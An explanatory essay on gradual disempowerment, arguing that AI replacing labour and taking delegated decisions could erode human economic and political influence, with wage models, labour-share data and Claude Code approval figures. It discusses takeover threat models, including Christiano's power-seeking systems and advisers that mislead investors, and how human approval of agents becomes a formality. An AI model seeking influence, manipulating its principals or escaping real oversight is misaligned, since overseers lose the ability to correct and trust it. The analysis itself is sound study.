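# Diminishing human influence over the economy as AI takes over economic roles, and what it means for national power

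## What influence over an economy consists of, and the claim that AI erodes it

People shape what an economy produces by working in it, spending in it, owning parts of it and governing it. Some AI researchers, and more recently some economists, argue that AI could weaken these forms of influence as machines take over work and decisions that used to need a person. They say this could happen slowly and without anyone planning it, and that governments would lose some of their control over markets in the process. The usual name for this process is gradual disempowerment.

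An ordinary purchase involves all four channels. Suppose a parent buys a child's winter coat for 60 dollars. The shop reorders the coats that sell and drops the ones that don't, so the purchase very slightly influences what the shop stocks and what the factory makes. The people who sewed, shipped and sold the coat also have influence. If a machinist can find a better job across town, the factory has to pay her more or lose her, and that affects what coats cost and where firms make them. The shop's shareholders, many of them saving for retirement, elect the directors who decide whether profits go into new branches or dividends. The government taxes the sale, restricts the chemicals in the dye and bans hood cords that catch on playground slides.

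The channels also depend on one another. Most people get their spending money, and the savings they use to buy shares, from their wages, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing pay. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If it fell a long way, people would lose influence as consumers, shareholders and taxpayers, as well as bargaining power at work.

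### Influence people use, and influence they simply have

Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, boycott a brand, go on strike or regulate an industry. People also have implicit influence, even when they don't intend to use it, because firms and states cannot function without their work, spending and cooperation. The machinist in the coat factory isn't campaigning for better conditions, but her employer treats her tolerably because the factory needs people to sew the coats.

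Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike is a deliberate attempt to influence an employer, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers back. A boycott likewise works only if the firm needs the boycotters' money.

"Influence" here covers more than persuasion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote an early version of the argument, counted control of the military as a central example. In a 2019 comment thread, he said he preferred "influence" to "power" because it is more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is.

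People can also hand over influence by delegation, which means letting an AI agent make decisions that a person used to make, such as what to buy, whom to hire or where to invest. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks and makes decisions on someone's behalf with little step-by-step direction. If a parent asks an agent for a warm coat under 60 dollars, the parent still pays, but the agent chooses the brand and the shop, and so has a small influence over which factory gets the business.

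### Income and influence can part ways

People can become richer while losing influence over the economy. To use invented figures, suppose an economy produces goods and services worth 100 a year. People decide how to use 80 of that, and automated firms and funds decide how to use the other 20 with no person involved. Some decades later, output has grown to 1,000 at unchanged prices, and people decide how to use 160. They are twice as rich, but their share of the decisions has fallen from 80% to 16%, and most new mines, power stations and factories serve the other 840.

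People's share of control over the economy can also rise while the amount they control falls. If output fell from 100 to 50 and the part people directed fell from 80 to 45, they would be much poorer but would command 90% of the economy instead of 80%.

A person's influence over the economy depends on the source of their income as well as its size. A nurse who earns $40,000 a year has a kind of leverage over the hospital because they can quit. Someone who receives $40,000 a year as a government grant can buy the same things but lacks that leverage because they have no work to withhold.

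Christiano made a similar distinction in *What failure looks like*, the March 2019 post that prompted that comment thread. He gave increasing one's wealth on paper as an example of a goal that is easy to measure but differs from what people really want, which is effective control over resources. He imagined investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

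### How the idea developed

Scott Alexander described something close to this in a 2016 Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?* He imagines a car battery company whose inventor believes in progress, whose workers have families to feed, whose chief executive wants a yacht and whose final customer is a mother driving her child to soccer. He then replaces these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the company and an automated fund owns it. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each replacement makes sense for profits, but by the end the company has no connection to anything a person wanted. Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up this way. Firms start out selling to people, or to firms that sell to people, so he thought a closed loop of machines trading with machines would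 form only by accident.

Christiano's 2019 version is about measurement. He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be scored, such as raising profit or lowering reported crime, and that over time these goals diverge from what people care about. He expected people to get richer for a while as this happened, and reasonable observers to disagree about whether anything was wrong. A name very close to the present one appeared in February 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), which asks whether an AI takeover could happen gradually.

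The fullest statement of this argument is "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. That July, they took the argument to the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts the slow process they describe with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more commonly discuss. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the argument to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which starts from the stream of new AI assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

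### The argument, premise by premise

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defended the paper at length in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The argument in the paper and the interview rests on five premises. These are different kinds of claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

1. Economies serve people partly because firms and states depend on them. Employers need workers, shops need customers and treasuries need taxpayers, so whoever runs these institutions has had reasons to keep people healthy, schooled and fairly content. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," as Duvenaud put it. This is an economic claim about firms and a political one about states, and history is the place to check both.

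2. AI removes the dependence. AI is a substitute for labour when it can do the work instead of people, and a complement when it makes their work more valuable. The premise is that substitution wins. It would do so most completely under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, though sources define the term differently in detail. This is an economic claim, about costs, wages and what machines can do.

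3. Explicit influence then weakens too. Strikes and boycotts lose their force for the reasons given above. Votes are the harder case, since elections can go on as before, and the worry is that a government which no longer lives on its people's work has less reason to heed them. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and little on taxes on its people. This is a political claim.

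4. Losses in one part of society speed up losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and that shifts in culture change how people vote and spend. A firm that has automated its workforce might, for instance, spend part of the savings on lobbying for looser rules on automation. This claim is economic and political at once, and it is what turns several separate problems into one.

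5. Nobody can safely hold back alone. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better loses business to one that doesn't. Between countries the stake is national power, a state's ability to get what it wants from other states and the economic, military and human resources behind that ability. A state that rations its compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI, may fall behind. In the worst case a rival gains a decisive economic advantage, a lead in AI that feeds on itself until others can no longer catch up economically. This is a strategic claim: it concerns what each party does in view of what the others will do.

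Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could suffer an effectively irreversible loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture. They call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers permanent losses of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

Whether a loss of influence is irreversible is a separate and important question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency at a given moment from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence. A low score doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Laws and offices are a poor guide to whether that has happened, because formal authority can outlast effective influence. A parliament, for example, could go on passing budgets that no longer change much. The paper also doesn't treat dependence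 on AI as disempowerment in itself, since people may rely heavily on a system that they can still correct or replace.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome would be for ordinary people depends on whether their disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of economic decisions, like the people in the invented economy whose share fell to 16% as their income doubled. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs.

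Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and to be pleasant. Goods and services get cheaper and better, and people may enjoy something like luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. After enough doublings, he expects some basic resource to become scarce again, so that people have to bid against machines for it. He doesn't claim to know whether it would be land, energy or something else. If food, housing and energy cost people 40 out of their 160 in the invented economy, and competing demand pushed those prices up fivefold, the same basics would cost 200. That is more than their whole income, even though they are twice as rich as their grandparents.

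Duvenaud compares humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the new industries coming, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As far as he understands the history, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He does not think humans must decline as far. He grants that they might collect some small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

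### Why no AI has to seek power

Most well-known accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that pursues its own goals against its makers. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making AI systems do what their operators want. Christiano wrote about what would happen if alignment failed, and the second half of his post concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues dropped the assumption that alignment fails, and their argument is meant to hold even if every AI faithfully follows its operator. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an article for The Guardian Weekly, Duvenaud (2025) wrote that losing control this way wouldn't take any plots and would happen by default if AI and robotics keep improving.

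Obedient machines serve the aims of whoever runs them, and those people are already competing with each other. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers half regret watching it, and the people who make it know what it is, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every producer a perfectly loyal AI would not change that incentive. His other example is surgery. Once machines operate more safely than people do, even a society that would love to keep human surgeons will consider it reckless for a hospital to use them.

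Human influence could also erode before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper on how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete first against teams of people and AI. It raises the concern that these teams may win on speed and skill while producing work that reflects human values less well than the work of a team of people alone. People would then lose some of their influence even while they still held the jobs.

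Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of human influence followed by something faster, such as a coup once the military no longer needs many soldiers. He calls obedient AI the biggest reason for hope, since it could warn people about what is happening and help them coordinate, but he says it is not at all clear which force would dominate in the long run.

### Substitute or complement

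Much of this starts from the claim that AI will replace labour on a large scale, and economists have heard similar claims before. The overview *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI will mainly replace workers or complement them, and whether the gains will reach wages or stay with the owners of AI. The standard objection is that there is always more useful work to do, and that people can find some of it at some wage even when machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that employing a person may be more trouble than it is worth, even at a very low wage. Firms wouldn't hire twelve-year-olds for important work even at a dollar an hour, and adults could end up in a similar position in an economy built around machines.

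In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) suggests that the past may be a misleading guide to the effects of AI. Motors replaced human muscle, but electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, which made human brains more useful. In his account, this greatly expanded the number of jobs handling information inside large organisations, and the literate middle class that filled those jobs may have helped democracy to spread. AI substitutes for the ability that the earlier technology complemented. Myerson fears that it will push people out of those jobs and leave larger organisations under the direction of fewer people, so that the change in demand for labour also changes who holds power.

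## How automation moves income and spending away from workers

Machines rarely take over a whole job, so economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. In the coat factory, people cut cloth, sew it, check the seams and pack the boxes. Suppose the owner buys a machine that cuts cloth. The cutters now need other work, and when they apply for jobs in sewing and packing, the extra applicants hold down pay there. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the machine also makes coats cheaper to produce. If the factory sells more coats as a result, it needs more sewing, checking and packing, which pushes pay up through what economists call the productivity effect.

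The factory may also create work that didn't exist before, such as looking after the cutting machine or fitting coats to individual customers. The economist Justin Wolfers, drawing on Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, writes in his newsletter Platypus Economics that new tasks at which people are especially valuable tend to raise the demand for workers, while automating the tasks they already do tends to lower it.

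### As machines approach the last task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend this approach to all human work, which they divide into tiny tasks and rank by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by the compute a machine would need. Walking over uneven ground, though easy for people, needs far more compute than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that rises as computers improve. The economy needs all the tasks together, as making a coat needs both cutting and sewing, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

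Korinek and Suh are less hopeful than many economists that new tasks will provide work for people. They point out that prompt engineering, though a new job, consists of old operations, such as deciding what output you want, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each operation, combining the operations in a new way doesn't create work that only people can do.

Whether workers are scarce then depends on a simple comparison. Call the amount of capital K and the amount of labour L. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as the fraction of tasks that machines can do is below

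K / (K + L).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Past it, there isn't enough useful work in human-only tasks for everyone, so some people return to tasks that machines also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

The fall can be abrupt. In one example with those ten units of capital, and with tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of the tasks. Wages then drop by around 85% as that share rises to 91%. At that point the economy produces eleven times as much as it would with no automation, but a worker earns exactly the same.

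From then on, AI is a perfect substitute for labour. Output is A × (K + L), where A stands for productivity, so one more worker adds as much as one more unit of capital. Normally, workers gain when other people accumulate capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, illustrates this with hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, while the hands become more valuable. Under perfect substitution, workers no longer gain in this way. If L stays at 1 while K grows from 10 to 99, the wage stays the same and labour's share of income falls from 9% to 1%.

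### The race between automation and investment

Until then, investment pushes wages up, because every new machine makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. So wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster.

Suppose there are always some tasks left that only people can do, but machines take over a fixed percentage of them each year. With the values from Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas give two thresholds. If machines take less than 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow in step with output. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep rising, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income dwindles. (The paper's formal statement has the labour share tending to one in this range, which doesn't fit its own growth rates.) Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings and stay there.

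Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios, all of which start with machines able to do about 61% of tasks and labour receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
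| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large fraction quickly, with a long tail of hard tasks left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level, going by the paper's parameters, while the economy settles into growth of 18% a year. These are not forecasts, because the speed of automation is an assumption. The 5 and 20 years come from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave in May 2023. But the baseline scenario suggests that rising pay is poor evidence that workers are safe, since pay rises there before it collapses.

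### What people earn once machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do every kind of useful work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall unless that work expanded too, as with producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while it stays at the same scale. He suggests that this may include hospitality, the arts and the courts. Under these assumptions, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

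The cost of the compute that could replace a worker limits that worker's pay. Suppose the compute that could replace an accountant could instead produce $50,000 worth of other things a year. No employer would pay the accountant more than $50,000 a year, because a machine would be cheaper. The accountant's work is still worth something, since it frees the compute for other uses, but its value no longer rises as the economy grows.

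Meanwhile, output grows with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. If machines supply another 100 units, workers receive at most half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, workers receive at most 1%, even though their pay hasn't changed.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, although brain capacity is only a rough guide to the computing power needed to do a person's job.

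Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI, because if they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn what they used to. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but much of the difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which people work without compute. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machines that require human labor, so their wages have further to fall. At the bottom they earn what people without machines would earn, which is in effect the minimum in Restrepo's model.

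It is a low floor for anyone used to modern wages. People who left to set up such a zone today would want farmland, power stations and factories, and would have to bid against the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if resources other than compute and skill are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that the total income from wages and such resources would still rise. That rise in total income would help people who own some land, but not tenants.

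The model also allows very different paths to the same outcome. If a shortage of compute limits automation, machines take over gradually and total wages rise as they do. If the limit is instead the lack of a better algorithm, a breakthrough can automate a task almost overnight, and workers with no other task to move to take an immediate pay cut.

### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to doubt that machines could ever make people useless. Suppose that in an hour a unit of compute can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means ten fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense to leave the cooking to the person and pay them up to ten reports a meal.

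Some people extend this to superintelligence. They compare humans to ants and argue that an AGI would still find it worth trading with the ants, because its own time always has another use. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper formalizes this idea.

This version gives workers much less than they might hope for. As compute multiplies, reports become plentiful and meals relatively scarce, so the price of a meal climbs towards ten reports. At that price it becomes worthwhile to have machines cook too, so the price rises no further, however rich the economy becomes. If better robots later allow a unit of compute to cook 100 meals an hour, the most a cook can charge for a meal falls to one report. Comparative advantage guarantees the cook a wage above zero, but that wage may be too low to live on. The model also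 leaves out the trouble of employing someone, which is why Duvenaud thinks firms might not hire people even at very low pay.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The better reply is that machines may never be able to do everything. If a few important things still need people, cheap AI makes those things the scarce ones, and spending shifts towards them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* allows that labour's share of income could then rise. Past evidence supports this reply quite well. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. The essay nevertheless predicts that robots and computers will eventually remove this need for people.

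*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a response to the essay, calls the point where labour's share reaches zero a knife-edge, and argues that the economy must first pass through a long period in which people still matter and standard economics applies. Korinek and Suh's mathematics partly supports this. If investors could instantly build all the capital they wanted, wages would rise until the last task was automated and only then fall. But if investment lags behind automation, wages fall earlier, while people still have tasks to do. The response's argument therefore holds only if some tasks are hard to automate and the easier ones are automated slowly enough for investment to keep up.

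It may also need plentiful raw materials. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and workers stop being scarce after 25. This happens even though some tasks always remain that only humans can do, because the shortage of minerals holds back investment. The hard tasks also might not employ many people. In another version of the model, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues the work of the majority.

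Societies could also choose to reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Restrepo is more sceptical about preferences for a human touch, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. His scepticism seems right for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less obviously so for judges. His ceiling on pay applies only if employers are free to choose the machine. A law that requires a human judge removes the ceiling for as long as the law lasts, which makes the judge's wage a political matter rather than an economic one.

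### A smaller share of a larger economy

Even a large fall in labour's share of income needn't make workers poorer. Tabarrok's post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (September 2026) calculates how far the share could fall before workers as a group lost income. It supposes that output per person would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that labour would get 60% of output. If AI raises growth to 5%, after ten years the economy is 1.05¹⁰ / 1.02¹⁰ = 1.34 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Labour's share can then fall to 60 / 1.34, or about 45%, before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI.

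Setting today's output at 100 shows where the rest goes.

| | Today | Ten years on, without AI | Ten years on, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 122 | 163 |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 73 | 73 |
| All other income | 40 | 49 | 90 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Tabarrok's arithmetic correctly shows that after ten years workers are 22% better off than today, just as they would have been without AI. But the extra 41 units of output from AI all go to income other than wages. If people and firms spend what they receive, wages pay for 60% of purchases today and 45% in ten years. At the same growth rates, the share could fall to 34% after twenty years and 25% after thirty, and Tabarrok's test would still show no loss to workers.

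He also considers a more dramatic case, based on the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which growth reaches 10% a year and labour's share falls to 22.9%. Keeping workers on their old path would then take a transfer of only 5.3% of output, part of which could come through lower payroll taxes. This is a good argument that compensating the losers would be affordable. But even with the transfer, workers would account for only about 28% of spending, and the transfer would not give them the leverage that comes from being able to quit.

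Tabarrok notes that his figures cover workers as a group and that particular occupations could suffer badly. He also concludes that labour's share "by itself tells us surprisingly little" about how AI will distribute income. That's fair for living standards, which depend as much on growth as on labour's share, but the share is a much better guide to workers' influence over what the economy produces.

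### Who buys when wages shrink

Automation can continue even if it leaves workers with less to spend, although people often argue that it must limit itself. Firms need customers, but those customers don't have to be wage earners. Money that a firm no longer pays in wages goes to its owners, its suppliers or the government, or stays in the firm, and all of these can spend it. If they hoarded it instead, sales would suffer, which could cause a slump.

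Wealthy owners are the most obvious replacement. Wolfers cites Treasury estimates that the top tenth of American families receive about two-fifths of labour income but roughly four-fifths of positive capital income. If other income went to families in those proportions, the top tenth's share of all income would rise from 56% to 62% in Tabarrok's first example. Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) uses the Citigroup strategists' term "plutonomy" for an economy that depends on the fortunes of the rich, so that most households' spending hardly matters.

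Firms could become larger buyers than households. By Korinek and Suh's formulas, the economy puts about 22% of its output into replacing and adding capital at the start of their simulations, and 56% once machines can do everything. In the model, a household owns all the capital and invests to consume later, so all investment still serves what people want. Real companies, however, keep part of their profits and decide for themselves what to buy.

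Companies already retain earnings on a large scale. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the panic over labour's falling share of income is unfounded because most of the growth in corporate profits went into earnings that firms kept for reinvestment, which rose by 168%. Dividends and interest paid by private enterprises rose by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, more slowly than household and government income, which rose by 72%. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that shareholders are pocketing the gains, but it is less reassuring about who directs spending, since company managers, rather than workers or shareholders, decided what to do with the retained money.

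AI agents complicate the picture only a little if we track whose money they spend. An agent that orders a family's groceries spends the family's money, and the family can overrule it. An agent that buys for a mining company spends the company's revenue. If the mine sells to chip makers, and the chip makers sell to data centres that run purchasing agents, many orders pass between machines before anything reaches a household. Alexander doubted that such a loop would ever close completely, but even without a closed loop, households lose influence if the budgets of mines and data centres grow faster than their own.

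The current investment boom may show an early sign of this. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the American economy, especially house building and manufacturing. Data centres use a great deal of capital and employ very few people, so moving investment into them lowers the demand for labour. This can happen even if the AI they run replaces no workers. Krugman expects slower wage growth as a result, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

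### What the figures show so far

The American labour share, or workers' share of nonfarm business output, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Another measure gives a lower figure, 49.6% for the third quarter, because it divides pay and benefits by all the income in the economy. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

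Economists have long treated labour's share of income as stable. John Maynard Keynes called its constancy "a bit of a miracle", and *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes the split between labour and capital as roughly constant for centuries. Krugman, however, writes that the American economy has increasingly rewarded wealth over work for 25 years. Both descriptions are accurate for their own periods, but the share is no longer stable. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, it hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century and then began a sustained decline in the early 2000s.

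Krugman is right that labour's share has fallen, but the decline is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Wolfers cites research by Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of it to business owners relabelling their pay as profit and to changes in how businesses are legally organised. If that proportion holds for the whole fall since 2000, around 7 of the 11 percentage points are a real shift. Some of what goes to owners also just replaces worn-out equipment. After subtracting depreciation, Wolfers gets a labour share of 64.3%, which is low for that measure. Capital's share is then about 36%, still within the 20% to 40% that *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives as its historical range in the developed world.

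AI can't have caused most of this, because the share had been falling for two decades before companies began using today's AI systems. Wolfers mentions global trade, which made it easier to move factories or threaten to, and the growth of very large firms that need less labour for each dollar of sales. AI may have contributed little even to the recent productivity gains. Fortune (2026), in an article quoting the economist Daco, attributes them to a decade of older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring.

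The employment figures look more like a hiring freeze than widespread replacement of workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked did not change. Over the whole year, hours rose by 0.2%, output per hour by 2.4% and real hourly pay by only 0.7%. When productivity grows faster than real pay, labour's share of income usually falls. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) described job openings as scarce in February. An International Business Times headline in early December put weekly claims for unemployment benefits at multi-decade lows, so employers don't seem to be dismissing many people either.

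The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, and lists investment first among the contributors. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion from the previous quarter. The release has no separate figure for AI, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from data centres.

One quarter of high productivity growth is weak evidence of an AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for the quarter at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Tabarrok's more reassuring cases depend on AI raising growth to 4% a year or more for a decade, but so far labour's share of income has been falling without such an increase.

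## How economic decisions pass from people to machines

Falling wages change whose money firms compete for. Delegation changes who decides how to spend the money, even when nobody's income changes.

### From advice to acting alone

Suppose the shop that sells the coats installs software to forecast demand. At first the software suggests how many coats to order, and the shop's buyer weighs this against her experience. After a good season, she lets it fill in the order form, which she checks and signs. Then the shop stops requiring her approval, and orders go out every Friday at five unless she objects. A year later, the orders go out without her and she reads a monthly summary, though the software may not have changed in that time.

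Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, divides the path into slightly different stages, in which AI first calculates, then advises, then makes decisions towards an objective a person has set, and finally interprets or sets the objectives itself. He gives credit scoring as an example of advice, and algorithmic trading and the pricing of adverts as examples of delegated decisions. He thinks the economy is moving rapidly from advice to delegation. The coat shop never reaches the last stage, because its software orders coats only to serve the shop's goal of selling them.

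The move to approval by default is easy to overlook because nobody loses the right to object. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, employees can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. That takes effort, so a busy employee will often let a doubtful assignment stand.

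Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have gone through these steps quickly, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on them. The agent used to ask permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were evidently willing to refuse when a question seemed worth their attention.

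To compare human review with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code. Neither point seems likely to explain such a large gap, and the decline over a session looks like fatigue.

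On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent goes back to asking a person for approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. On this evidence, the change probably made users safer. It also moved approval decisions that each programmer had been making, however carelessly, to a check that one company designs.

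People also let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. This can be better supervision, provided they are actually watching.

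### Who signs and who decides

Economists distinguished the right to make decisions from effective control over them long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first formal authority and the second real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, executives may dominate the directors, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Differences in information explain this. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but risks choosing something worse if the subordinate knows much more.

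In their model, a boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the option she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth on average a fraction α of B because his aims differ from hers. Her expected gain, before the cost of finding things out, is

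E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Say the boss manages lending at a bank, the subordinate is a piece of software, and the best decision on a loan file is worth $100 to her. The software has enough information to decide on 90% of files, and its decisions on those are worth $80 each to her. If she studies half the files closely, she can expect $86 a file, and if she studies a tenth of them, $74.80. The extra study is worth $11.20 a file, so she will do it if it costs less than that.

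If the software improves until it knows enough 99% of the time and gives her 95% of the best result, the same extra study adds only about $2.40. A sensible manager will then stop reading most of the files. If she still reads a tenth, the software has real authority over 89% of them, even though her title, signature and legal responsibility have not changed.

One of the main reasons Aghion and Tirole offer for a boss to give up formal authority is that human subordinates show more initiative when nobody can overrule them. Software does not need that encouragement, so a firm has less reason to give it formal authority. The firm can keep all the formal authority while losing most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole also think real authority shifts to subordinates when bosses are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and both conditions are likely to become more common as agents produce more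 proposals, and produce them faster.

Even a manager who studies every proposal can lose control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still give final approval. For example, a buyer might choose carefully between three coat factories without seeing the forty others that the software left out.

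*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a test for approval that was written for research teams but suits a bank just as well. Approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Explanations and confidence scores aren't enough by themselves, since they have not reliably improved how people and machines perform together. A person whose approval is only a formality may still be blamed for results they couldn't control.

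### Why firms hand decisions over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes four pressures towards delegation. It argues that the competition that pushes firms to replace workers also puts firms with strict human oversight at a disadvantage, because AI will make faster and better decisions about investments, supplies and resources. A bank whose managers study half the loan files has higher costs than one whose managers study a tenth, and it may take a day to answer when its rival takes a minute. But a bank that delegates before the software is good enough makes bad loans, which also puts it at a disadvantage.

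Once delegation does work, cheap copying lets it spread quickly. Training a good loan officer takes years, and training a second takes just as long. A bank can run a thousand copies of a working system for the cost of the computing, keep them going all night and update them together. (It also gets the same mistake a thousand times.)

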